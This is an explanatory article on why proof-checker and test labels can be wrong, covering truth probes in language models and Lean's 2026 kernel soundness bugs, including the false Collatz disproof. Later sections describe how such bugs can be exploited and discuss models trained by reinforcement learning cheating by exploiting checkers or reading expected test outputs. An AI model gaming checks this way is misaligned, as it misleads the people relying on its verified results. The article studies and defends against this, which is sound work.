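# How proof checkers and program tests give wrong labels, and what the errors do to the choice among truth features

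## What machine-checked labels are and why a few of them are wanted

A machine-checked label is a verdict (true or false, correct or incorrect) that a computer reaches by checking a proof or running tests, with no person judging the answer. Mathematicians use these labels to confirm long proofs, and programmers use them to decide whether new code works. Another proposed use is in studying AI models. The internal activity of a large language model carries information about whether a statement is true, but also about what people believe and what the writer of a text believes. A few reliable labels might show which internal signal is which. How well that works depends on how often the labels are wrong and which claims they are wrong about.

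### Searching a model for truth without labels

Developers usually train a model to give true answers by rating its output or by showing it answers that people consider correct, so the model can learn people's mistakes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid human judgement altogether. They searched the model's activations (the numbers the network computes between input and output), rather than its written answers, for a feature with the properties that truth must have.

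Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" It turns each question into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No", and records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and likewise for "No", so that the final word itself counts for less. A probe, here a weighted sum of the activations squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, converts each result into a probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity, averaged over all questions, as small as possible:

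(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The squared difference on the left penalizes inconsistency. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they must for a statement and its negation. But it is also zero for a useless probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, so the term on the right penalizes lack of confidence. That term is 0.25 per question for such a probe, and zero only when one of the two statements gets probability 0.

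The training uses no correct answers. The probes still averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained on the correct answers. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real ones, the accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy did not fall.

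The formula gives the same score to a probe that assigns 1 to true statements and to its opposite, which assigns 1 to false ones. The researchers did use labels here, since they evaluated the probe by taking whichever reading scored higher on the test set, a choice that takes one bit of information.

### Why several features pass

Many features besides truth and its opposite pass. One example involves two questions and a model that has just read a text by someone who knows astronomy but makes arithmetic mistakes.

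| Feature | Can the naked eye see the Great Wall of China from the Moon? | Does 17 × 6 equal 102? |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | No | Yes |
| What many people believe | Yes | Yes |
| What the text's writer believes | No | No |

Every row gives each question one answer and rules out the opposite answer, so every row brings the formula to zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved more generally, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe reproduces that property and achieves the best possible score. The theorem leaves open whether training would find such a probe, or whether a weighted sum of activations could express it. So they also ran experiments, giving film reviews to a 70-billion-parameter model. To each review they added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, along with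 a remark that Alice is an expert whom everyone copies. Contrast-consistent search and two simpler unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion and largely ignored the review. When the researchers instead ended each review with "Banana" or "Shed" at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance.

A candidate truth feature is a direction in a model's activations, or a function of them, that might represent whether a statement is true. In more capable models, the most worrying alternative is probably that it represents human opinion instead. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) points out that future models will likely be very good at predicting what people think and say, and that a model trained naively on human judgements might imitate the judges, including their errors.

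Collin Burns later argued for collecting all the features that pass and then choosing among them. Burns expected two to eight candidates, so one to three bits of information would be enough to choose, and thought that even 1,024 candidates, or ten bits, would change little. The list may be longer than Burns expected. If a network stores groups of facts separately, such as what one political party or one side of a scientific dispute believes, many combinations of those groups could also pass the consistency test. Burns also hoped to make the choice without labels. For example, on questions nobody knows the answer to, a feature for what people would answer should give probabilities near 50%, while a feature for the truth should still give probabilities near 0 or 100%.

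Trusted labels supply the same bits more directly. A trusted label is a verdict taken as given when judging other things. In the table, a trusted "No" to the first question rules out popular belief, and a trusted "Yes" to the second rules out the writer's belief. If the second label were wrongly "No", the writer's belief would match both labels and truth would match only one.

A label also has to be on an example where the candidate features disagree. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this point about probes fitted only to contexts in which a model answers truthfully. The correct answer and the model's output are the same in those contexts, so the fit cannot show which one the probe tracks. The paper recommends adding labelled deceptive examples wherever they exist.

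*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) reports a related experiment on choosing among whole AI agents rather than features inside one model. Picking the agent that did best on a few labelled questions began to beat a family of label-free methods at 5 labels on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and at 20 on ARC, a set of school science questions. On a third set, SciQ, the differences stayed below 0.015. The labels were far less useful for tuning a threshold in the label-free method. On MMLU, this beat the automatic setting only from about 40 labels. Small numbers of labels therefore seem useful mainly for choosing from a short list. The number needed for a given list is calculated later.

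For features inside a model, the evidence is less encouraging so far. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods on Llama 3.1 models from 2024. Most of the methods picked up whatever feature was most prominent. On statements collected by a fact-checking site, that was political leaning rather than factual accuracy. Extracting several features in the hope that one would be right helped only some of the time, as did using labels from an easy task (comparing the sizes of numbers) to exclude the wrong features. Those labels, though, came from a task much easier than the one the researchers cared about, which is one reason to want labels on hard claims.

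### Why proofs and tests appeal

People cannot supply those labels by judging the claims themselves. If they did, a feature that tracks human judgement would match every label, including the mistaken ones, and the data would give no reason to choose a feature that tracks truth instead. To tell the two features apart, we need claims that people get wrong or cannot assess, labelled by some other source.

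Formal proof can provide this in quantity. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration of more than fifty people who studied 4,694 algebraic laws. Each law is an identity for a single operation ◇, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x. For each of the 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws, the collaborators asked whether the first implies the second. Some of the answers are far from obvious. For example, the law x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z) holds only in systems with a single element, and every known proof of this began with a computer. Human moderators could not have reviewed claims on that scale, so contributors had to submit their proofs in Lean, a program that checks them. About 37% of the implications were true and 63% false, so the project produced labels of both kinds.

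Program tests are attractive for similar reasons. Running a program takes few resources, nobody has to read the code, and a persuasive explanation of why the code works does not affect the result.

Machine-checked labels cover only mathematics and software. Someone who uses them to choose a feature and then applies that feature to medicine or history assumes that it tracks truth in those subjects too. Burns and colleagues found that a probe trained on one dataset often worked about as well on another, but their datasets were ordinary language tasks such as sentiment and topic classification, which differ less from one another than proofs do from everyday claims.

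### From a claim to a verdict in a proof assistant

A proof assistant is software in which users write statements and proofs in a formal language and which checks the proofs mechanically. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are well-known examples. Here is a theorem in Lean, with the statement on the first line and the proof on the second:

```lean
theorem diff_nonneg (a b : Nat) : 0 ≤ a - b := by
  exact Nat.zero_le (a - b)
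```

Suppose someone wrote this theorem to prove the informal claim that the difference of two natural numbers is never negative. This is the labelled claim, meaning the claim that people will take the label to be about. It is false, since 2 − 3 = −1, but Lean accepts the theorem without malfunctioning.

The formal statement, in the first line, introduces two natural numbers, a and b, and asserts that 0 is less than or equal to a − b. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another must give a natural number, so by convention the result is 0 whenever the ordinary difference would be negative. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives 2 − 3 = 0 and 2/0 = 0 as examples of such conventions. The subtraction convention makes the formal statement trivially true.

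In the proof script, the word "by" opens a list of tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. The tactic "exact" supplies a finished proof, in this case the library theorem that zero is less than or equal to every natural number.

The **elaborator** translates what the user typed into Lean's much simpler core language. It works out that the 0 is a natural number and that the minus sign means subtraction with the cut-off at zero. It also runs the tactics and produces a proof term, which spells out the whole argument. Here the term is a function that takes any a and b and applies the library theorem to a − b. A faulty tactic can produce a faulty term, but Lean's developers note that this does not endanger the system's soundness, because every term still has to pass the kernel. But the elaborator also translates the statement being proved, and no later stage checks that the translated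 statement is what the author meant.

The kernel is the small part of the system that decides whether a proof is accepted. In Lean's logic a statement is a type and its proof is a term of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by checking that the term has the right type. It looks up the library theorem in the environment, which is the record of definitions and theorems available so far, and confirms that applying the theorem to a − b yields exactly the formal statement. Lean then adds the new theorem to the environment. Kernels have had bugs, and programmers have written independent versions of Lean's C++ kernel in Rust and in Lean itself. According to Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation*, the project welcomes these versions as a means of cross-checking.

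An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms. Users may add more, but Lean cannot check whether the additions are consistent. Lean's *Axioms* gives an example in which someone declares a contradiction as an axiom and then proves 2 = 5 in one more line. The placeholder `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, also uses an axiom, one that can prove any statement. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, and the theorem above depends on none.

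Two blue check marks beside a theorem in the Lean editor show that the kernel accepted a proof of that statement, given everything declared or imported before it. They appear even if an earlier theorem contains "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof, so careful users also print the axioms the proof depends on. Lean's manual describes a stricter procedure for proofs that may be deliberately misleading, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. A tool named comparator checks that the submitted statement matches a trusted copy, builds the proof in isolation and can run several kernels on it. This procedure still assumes that the logic is sound, that the tool and its isolation work, that no bug affects all the kernels at once, and that the trusted copy of the statement means what people think it means.

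The last assumption fails in the example. The verdict is correct for the formal statement but wrong as a label on the informal sentence. This is a false accept, meaning that the check passes something that is wrong. Bolan and colleagues stress that only human review can catch this kind of mistake.

The opposite error, a false reject, occurs when the check fails something that is right. The same convention can cause one. In ordinary arithmetic, (a − b) + b always equals a, but with natural numbers in Lean, (2 − 3) + 3 equals 3. The formal version is therefore false, and Lean will accept a proof of its negation. Using that result to label the ordinary claim would mark a true claim as false. Lean gives no result for a statement that nobody has proved or refuted, so scoring every unproved statement as false would add false rejects that the proof assistant did not cause.

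### From a specification to a verdict in a test suite

The labelled claim for a program is usually that it meets its specification, the description of what it should do. For example, a program's specification might be to take a list of numbers and a target, and return two numbers from different positions in the list that add up to the target.

The specification covers every possible list, but a test suite covers only a few. Suppose the tester chooses two inputs and writes down the expected output for each: "1 and 8" for the list 1, 4, 5, 8 with target 9, and "3 and 7" for the list 3, 5, 7 with target 10. A program called a harness runs the submitted code on each input, stops it if it takes too long, and compares its output with the expected one. If every output matches, the code passes. The test oracle is whatever decides if the behaviour on a test counts as correct. Here it consists of the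 expected outputs and the rule that the code's answers must match them.

Suppose a programmer forgets that the two numbers must come from different positions. The program takes the first number and tries adding it to every number in the list, including itself, then moves on to the second number. It returns "1 and 8" and "3 and 7", and passes. Given the list 5, 3, 7 with target 10, it would wrongly return "5 and 5", but no test contains that list. This is a false accept, even though the harness worked as intended and the expected outputs were correct.

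A different program searches from the middle of the list outwards. For the list 1, 4, 5, 8 it returns "4 and 5", which satisfies the specification. The oracle accepts only "1 and 8", so it fails the program, which is a false reject. A better oracle would accept any pair whose sum and positions are correct, but not every task allows such a check.

In both cases the verdict correctly shows whether the outputs for certain inputs met certain expectations, but the labelled claim is much broader. A proof covers every case of its formal statement, whereas a pass on two inputs leaves all other inputs unchecked, so test labels can be wrong even when the tests were written without mistakes.

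### Where an error can enter

For a proof:

- **The informal claim.** The source may be ambiguous or may misstate the problem, in which case a faithful formal version inherits the fault.
- **The formal statement.** It may leave out a condition, use the wrong kind of number or contain assumptions that nothing can satisfy. The result can be a false accept or a false reject.
- **Definitions and notation.** A statement can look right while a symbol or an imported definition in it has an unexpected meaning.
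- **The axioms.** An added axiom may be false, or a "sorry" may remain somewhere in a theorem on which the proof relies.
- **The route to the kernel.** Software around the kernel may report success, or add a theorem to the environment, without a kernel check.
- **The kernel.** A programming error may let it accept a proof of a false statement or refuse a valid proof.
- **The report.** Scripts collect the verdicts and may attach them to the wrong claims or draw further conclusions from them. In the Equational Theories Project, Lean checked 597,582 implications and non-implications, and programs outside Lean derived the rest of the 22 million.

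For a program test:

- **The specification.** It may be vague, or may omit a requirement that the tests nevertheless enforce.
- **The chosen inputs.** They may miss the cases in which a wrong program misbehaves, which gives a false accept.
- **The expected outputs and the comparison rule.** A wrong expected output fails right programs and can pass wrong ones. A rule that is too strict rejects valid alternatives, and one that is too loose lets errors through.
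- **The harness.** A time limit, a missing software library or a difference between machines may fail a correct program, and a program that can alter the harness or read the expected outputs may pass without doing the task.

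## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture and Lean's kernel bugs of 2026

In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive computer searches have found no exception.

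The proof was invalid because it relied on a soundness bug, a programming error that lets a kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Over the next few weeks, people working with AI models found several more soundness bugs.

Lean had a good record until then. *Lean4Lean* (2024), Mario Carneiro's paper on a Lean kernel written in Lean itself, notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. Lean 4 is an almost complete rewrite. According to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and also began to write more and larger Lean proofs, so people started to wonder if an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. The sudden run of bugs is therefore probably a result of more searching, and is little evidence that the kernel had become worse.

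### From a disproof to a fix

On July 25 Ramana Kumar, a co-author of the formally verified proof checker Candle, published a repository containing the disproof, which Kumar had produced with AI assistance. The disproof contained no "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it. A week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker for Lean proofs, also accepted it. Nanoda is an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

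Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False, a contradiction, which Lean accepted, and filed it as issue 14576. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the reduction showed that the argument had nothing to do with the Collatz procedure and that the same trick would also have proved the conjecture. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers pushed a fix one hour after the report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, reviewed the fix, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

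Suppose someone had trusted the verdict and labeled "the Collatz conjecture is true" as false. Nobody could have said that the label was wrong, because nobody knew whether the conjecture was true. But the label would have contained no information, because Lean would have given the same verdict on any statement Kumar chose.

Lean's release notes (2026) for the corrected version, 4.32.2, warn that the bug worked even against comparator, the stricter check for untrusted proofs. Adding the version of nanoda from a week earlier as a second kernel would not have helped either, so the notes advise users to update nanoda as well as Lean.

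### Two missing checks

The kernel checks a proof by checking its type, so it should reject any expression whose parts do not fit together, such as one that adds 3 to a list. If it misses a type error, it can accept a proof of a false statement.

The bug in Lean's official kernel involved inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their values. A tree, for example, might consist of a number and a list of smaller trees. This is a nested inductive type, because the type being defined, "tree", appears inside another type, "list". The kernel handles this by generating an auxiliary type, here a special-purpose "list of trees", and then treating the two types as definitions that refer to each other.

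The type "List" has a parameter, which is the type of the things in the list. Most parameters show up in the data that a value stores, but a phantom parameter does not. For instance, a programmer might define a measurement type with the unit as its parameter. Measurements in metres and in feet would each store only a number, and the unit would serve only to prevent anyone from mixing them up.

When the kernel generated an auxiliary type, it dropped phantom parameters. It then checked the auxiliary type but not the expressions supplied for those parameters. Someone could put an ill-typed expression there and use it to derive a contradiction.

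The exploit needed a metaprogram, which is code that runs while Lean processes a file and can send a definition directly to the kernel. An ordinary definition would have failed because the elaborator checks these expressions and would have reported an error. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura considered this misguided, because the kernel is supposed to reject bad definitions even if every other part of Lean is faulty or malicious. An attacker could also bypass the elaborator by writing Lean's compiled files directly.

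nanoda did check the expressions in phantom positions. Its bug concerned projections, which take one field out of a value that contains several, such as the x-coordinate of a point. A projection in Lean's core language includes the name of the type from which it takes the field, and the old nanoda did not verify that name. Kumar's proof combined the two errors: the expression in the position that the official kernel skipped was one that the old nanoda accepted.

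Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda bug, and a fix appeared, a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. According to de Moura, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that the two reports came close together because models strong enough to find such bugs had only just become available.

A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because Carneiro had copied its treatment of inductive types from the official code. Carneiro and others are working on a proof that lean4lean is correct, but the proof had not yet covered inductive types. De Moura thinks finishing this part would have exposed the bug.

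### The other defects of the summer

The table lists the main defects that could lead to a false proof. Comparator exports a proof and checks it in a separate process, so some attacks that work inside a running copy of Lean fail against it.

| Defect | Fixed in version | Found by | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free variable in an opaque value | 4.32.1 (July 22) | Patrick Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator was not affected |
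| Unchecked phantom parameters | 4.32.2 (July 28) | Ramana Kumar with AI assistance | Old nanoda accepted the proof through a separate bug; lean4lean had the same bug |
| Misjudged universe level | 4.33.0 (August 10) | Daniel Selsam with an OpenAI cybersecurity model | nanoda caught it |
| Order-dependent equality cache | 4.33.1 (August 21) | Selsam with internal OpenAI models | nanoda caught both exploits |
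| Faulty test for propositions | 4.33.1 | Selsam with internal OpenAI models | nanoda accepted the false proof; developers believe lean4lean was unaffected |
| Reference-count overflow | 4.33.1 | Selsam with internal OpenAI models | nanoda was unaffected |
| Errors in the GMP arithmetic library | 4.33.1 | No finder named | Kernels that do not use GMP catch the errors |

**Missing checks on definitions.** A free variable is a placeholder, such as x, that nothing around it defines. Lean's kernel already rejected free variables in finished definitions and theorems, but it did not check for them in opaque declarations, whose values Lean hides from later proofs. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1 play down the danger, since exploiting the bug required a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted.

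After the Collatz incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel for bugs with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity. They found six more. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.0 classify three as soundness bugs, one as a possible soundness bug and two as not known to affect soundness. Only one of the six could produce a false proof that passed comparator when it ran without an external checker. That bug involved universe levels, the numbered layers into which Lean sorts its types. Propositions are in the lowest layer and follow special rules, and the kernel failed to recognize that some expressions could stand for that layer.

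The kernel constantly checks whether two expressions are equal by computation, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. Its test is reliable when it finds two expressions equal, but it is incomplete and can miss some equalities. To save time, the kernel also grouped expressions that had passed the test and treated everything in a group as equal, so its answer could depend on which expressions it had compared earlier.

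Suppose the kernel compares A with C and returns "no" because it fails to detect that they are equal. If it then finds that A equals B and that B equals C, it puts all three in one group, and the next time it compares A with C it correctly returns "yes". But other parts of the kernel relied on the same comparison always giving the same result.

Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.1 describe how an attacker could exploit this. For every inductive type, the kernel generates a general rule for defining functions and proofs by recursion. The rule has a type, which specifies its inputs and output, and a computation part, which determines the result. An attacker could choose input that made the two parts disagree, then use the disagreement to derive False. An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits. The developers replaced the groups with a simple record of each pair compared and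 added a check on the generated rules.

**A faulty test for propositions.** Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it has to prevent anyone from extracting data from a proof. For example, one proof of "there is a number below 10" might use 3 and another might use 7. If Lean let users extract those numbers, it would follow that 3 = 7.

The kernel guards against this by testing whether a value is a proof before it allows a projection. Part of the test checks whether the value's type is a proposition. When the kernel could not simplify an expression far enough to tell, the test returned "no" instead of rejecting the expression. The kernel then allowed the projection and extracted data from a value that it treated elsewhere as a proof. The official kernel contained a second copy of the faulty test, which needed its own fix.

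**Errors below the kernel.** Even a kernel with correct rules relies on other software to manage memory and do arithmetic. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter has 32 bits, so a program that created enough references could make it wrap around. Lean could then free memory that the kernel was still using, and an attacker could use this to build a proof of False. The attack needed a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The counter now stays fixed once it overflows.

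Lean also uses the GMP library to calculate with very large whole numbers. GMP versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can lead Lean to accept false results in rare cases, and the portable Linux releases of Lean had been using version 6.1.2. The developers required a newer GMP and limited each number the kernel handles to 128 megabytes by default.

According to Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.34.0, the bugs in the equality cache, the proposition test and the reference counter caused trouble only with deliberately constructed input. A mathematician who writes a proof in good faith is very unlikely to produce such input by accident, although an honest calculation might happen to use numbers that trigger the GMP errors. Lean's manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, so anyone who uses proofs as labels has to consider where they come from. These bugs hardly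 change the error rate for proofs that people wrote in good faith, but they matter more if the proofs come from a model that developers trained by rewarding it whenever Lean accepted its output.

False accepts of this kind would also be concentrated among claims that are false or too hard for the model to prove, because a model doesn't need to exploit a bug when it can find a real proof.

Another exploit that summer used a bug outside the kernel's rules. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows a few lines of code beside Lean's blue check marks. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced a real formal proof of the theorem, which was 13 million lines long. Ilunga's version exploited Lean's function for extracting part of a string, which misbehaved when given an extremely large position. Ilunga and colleagues found the bug, which affected every stable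 version up to 4.33.1, while trying out a new code-review method with GPT-5.6. Someone who read the code would have seen at once that it made no sense as a proof, but a script that recorded only the check marks would have labelled the theorem as proved.

### Do independent checkers help?

Lean's developers have long presented the ability to recheck stored proofs with independent kernels as a major strength. In slides from June 2026, they argue that disagreements between such kernels expose bugs that no single kernel would reveal. De Moura thinks the Collatz incident supports this approach. The disproof needed a different bug in each program to get past both Lean and nanoda, and the nanoda bug was already gone from the current version.

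Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew the opposite lesson. Two days after the fix, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. In the Collatz case, the independent checker nanoda had failed too. Paulson compares stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that it doesn't work either.

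Stored proofs take up a lot of memory, and Paulson considers them unnecessary. Since the 1970s, some proof assistants have used a programming language that lets only the kernel create objects of the type "theorem". Any theorem in the program must then have come from the kernel's rules of inference, even if its proof isn't stored.

Paulson's deeper objection is that Lean's kernel does too much, because it has built-in rules for inductive types, including nested ones. In Isabelle and the related systems HOL Light and HOL4, developers construct inductive types and recursive functions from a few basic axioms. This is tedious, but it happens outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people who care most about soundness.

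Later evidence suggests that a second checker is more useful than Paulson thought. On August 1, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all six mistakes Selsam found after the Collatz incident. Later that month, nanoda caught both exploits of the equality cache, and the reference-count attack did not affect it. A user who ran both kernels on any of these false proofs would have gotten different results from them.

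But nobody learned of these bugs through such a disagreement. Selsam was searching for errors in the official kernel, and the comparison with nanoda shows what nanoda would have caught. So Paulson's statement may still hold if read literally, since it is about errors that an independent checker detected in practice. Carneiro does report that the effort to prove a second kernel, lean4lean, correct led to the discovery and repair of one soundness bug.

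The equality-cache exploits only had to get past the official kernel, whereas the Collatz disproof also got past nanoda. The flaw in the proposition test is more worrying for de Moura's side, because nanoda accepted that false proof without needing a separate bug. An attacker who knows which checkers will be used on a proof can look for a bug they share or combine separate bugs from each.

Paulson's criticism of the kernel's design fits some of the bugs. The Collatz bug came from built-in support for nested inductive types, and both equality-cache exploits worked through the rules that the kernel generates for inductive types. Breitner thinks the theory of nested types was always plausible but agrees that the code for them requires awkward bookkeeping. In August he released a tool, lean-inductive-models, that rebuilds any inductive type from a few basic ones and proves that the usual rules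 hold. This is close to what Paulson recommends, and the tool also caught both equality-cache exploits. But a smaller set of rules would not have prevented the memory and arithmetic errors, which came from software that kernels of any design need in some form.

### A bet on expert review

Even if a false proof gets past the software, experts might spot it. In September 2026 two people who work on formal verification bet $256 on whether they would. One of them predicts that within a year someone will post a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, and that experts will need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. For the prediction to count, at least two experienced Lean programmers must have examined the proof and discussed it in Lean's main online forum. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong theorem statement.

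Both bettors expect more soundness bugs and expect AI models to exploit them. The bettor who predicts a successful deception has about eight years' experience with formal methods, though not as a Lean specialist. They argue that companies have a financial incentive to find tasks on which a computer can check a model's answers, because such tasks can be used for reinforcement learning, and that formal proof is perhaps the best example. Reinforcement learning often produces models that cheat, and the bettor sees no reason why Lean would be an exception. The bettor also draws on experience in computer security, where attackers have exploited even the physical properties of memory chips. As models improve, some of their tricks should be too subtle for a quick expert review to catch.

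The other bettor writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, and thinks that exploits are hard to hide from people who know the system:

- **Exploits tend to break when someone looks at them in another way.** If a user prints the malformed definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code and feeds it back to Lean, the elaborator reports an error. Lean's editor also fails when someone tries to inspect the definition.
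- **The necessary commands stand out.** Ordinary mathematics rarely needs the functions that alter how Lean reads a file or bypass its usual checks, so a text search can often find them.
- **Experts can examine the result safely.** Lean can export a finished proof to a file that contains only definitions and expressions. Investigators can study this file without running any of the attacker's code.

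The sceptical bettor worries most about the volume of generated code, because a small exploit is much harder to find in a hundred million lines. They admit they have thought less about misleading theorem statements, which are also enough for the other side to win the bet.

The Collatz disproof gives some support to the sceptic. Even the bettor who predicts a deception concedes that anyone who reviewed it, including Anthropic's model Claude, could tell it was cheating. However, a sudden disproof of a famous conjecture attracts much more suspicion than a dull technical lemma would. There is little evidence on whether models will cheat without being told to. In December, Breitner wrote that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. The bettor who predicts a deception notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of its bugs through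 deliberate searches or found some when a model cheated during training.

The bet covers only the most favourable case, a single important theorem on which two experts may spend days. Nobody will do that for each of ten thousand lemmas in a large set of labels. A script could still do the automatic part of the sceptic's approach by printing every definition as source code, feeding it back to Lean and setting aside the ones that fail.

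### Kernels with a proof of correctness

Breitner concluded from the summer's bugs that Lean needed a verified kernel, one proven never to accept a proof of a false statement. Carneiro's lean4lean project aimed at this but was unfinished. On July 30 Breitner asked Claude to build something less ambitious, a version of nanoda that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. If it simplified one expression to another, for example, it also had to prove that both stood for the same set. Within a few weeks the program could check a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but the extra proofs made it too slow for practical use. Breitner abandoned it and later created a kernel called con-leche, which has a single correctness proof that covers every run.

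Lean began shipping the con-leche kernel in October. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the kernel and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, this means that one can assign a set to every type and a member of that set to every expression of the type. The statement False corresponds to the empty set. A proof of False would have to be a member of that set, so con-leche cannot accept one.

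Type theory and set theory can model each other. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with additional axioms about very large sets. Carneiro constructed a similar model for Lean's own logic in 2019. Those results concern the logic, but the bugs of 2026 were in programs that implement it. The proof for con-leche covers the program's checking algorithm, so it rules out errors like the unchecked phantom parameters, the order-dependent cache and the faulty proposition test.

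The guarantee still depends on several assumptions:

- **The set theory is consistent.** If it contained a contradiction, a model in it would prove nothing. Few mathematicians worry about this.
- **The correctness proof is valid.** Lean's official kernel checked it, so a bug there could in principle have let a faulty proof through. Most of the known bugs needed specially constructed input, which makes an accident unlikely.
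- **The compiler and runtime work.** Lean's compiler translates con-leche into machine code, which then relies on Lean's runtime for memory and large numbers. An error like the reference-count overflow could therefore still produce a wrong verdict.

Breitner created another kernel, con-ron, to reduce the risk from the compiler and runtime. He used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. De Moura argues that Lean's compiler or runtime is very unlikely to have the same bug as Rust's, so a proof that passes both kernels is well protected. That protection also depends on Aeneas representing the behaviour of Rust programs correctly.

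A proof of consistency does not rule out false rejects, since a kernel that rejected everything would also be consistent. The evidence against false rejects comes from using con-leche. It checks all of Mathlib, which according to Hales contains nearly 300,000 theorems, in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on the same task. Mathematicians also used con-leche to help check a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November.

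Lean 4.35.0 makes rechecking easier with the command `lake check`, which exports a project and checks it with a stripped-down version of the official kernel, inside a sandbox that limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer. The option `--paranoid` also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and a build of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption. De Moura asks users to report any proof on which the kernels disagree. Paulson said he had never seen such a case.

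These tools do not yet work well for the largest projects. Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines of code, Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million, and one recent repository has more than 50 million. De Moura writes that the current method, which exports a whole project and checks it from the beginning, does not scale to these sizes, and that external kernels will need a more compact file format and a way to check only what has changed.

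People also have to run the checks. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-generated Lean code, and notes that by mid-November nobody had applied these tests systematically to those papers.

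## Kernel bugs in Rocq, Isabelle and other proof assistants

In March 2026, four months before the Collatz disproof, Tristan Stérin had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 search several kernels for proofs of False, with tips from experts on where to look. The model found seven in Rocq (called Coq until 2025), two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel.

Stérin cautioned that the tips for Rocq were more precise than the others. The number of bugs a search finds depends on how well people direct it as well as on how many bugs there are, so the counts cannot be used to rank the systems. The count for Lean was zero, but other people later found several soundness bugs in its official kernel that summer.

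### Twenty years of bugs in Rocq

Rocq's developers keep a public record, *critical-bugs.md*, of critical bugs since version 8.0 (2004). The copy that shipped with version 8.20 in 2024, before Stérin's search, lists 49 fixed bugs and six unfixed ones. Not all of them led to a proof of False, but Sozeau (2021) writes in *Touring the MetaCoq Project* that people report an accepted proof of False at least once a year.

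Sozeau attributes Rocq's kernel bugs to programming errors and unforeseen interactions between parts of the system. In thirty years nobody had found a contradiction in the logical rules themselves, although new axioms were sometimes inconsistent with them. The kernel that implements those rules has about 20,000 lines of OCaml and another 10,000 lines of C.

| Where the bug was | Fixed bugs | Example | How long it lasted |
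|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of expressions | 19 | Confusion between values of a type with more than 256 basic values | Version 8.1 to March 2015 |
| Universe levels | 7 | Missing constraints between levels | May 2006 to August 2019 |
| Basic typing rules | 6 | Faulty check that recursive functions terminate | Probably version 5.10 to December 2008 |
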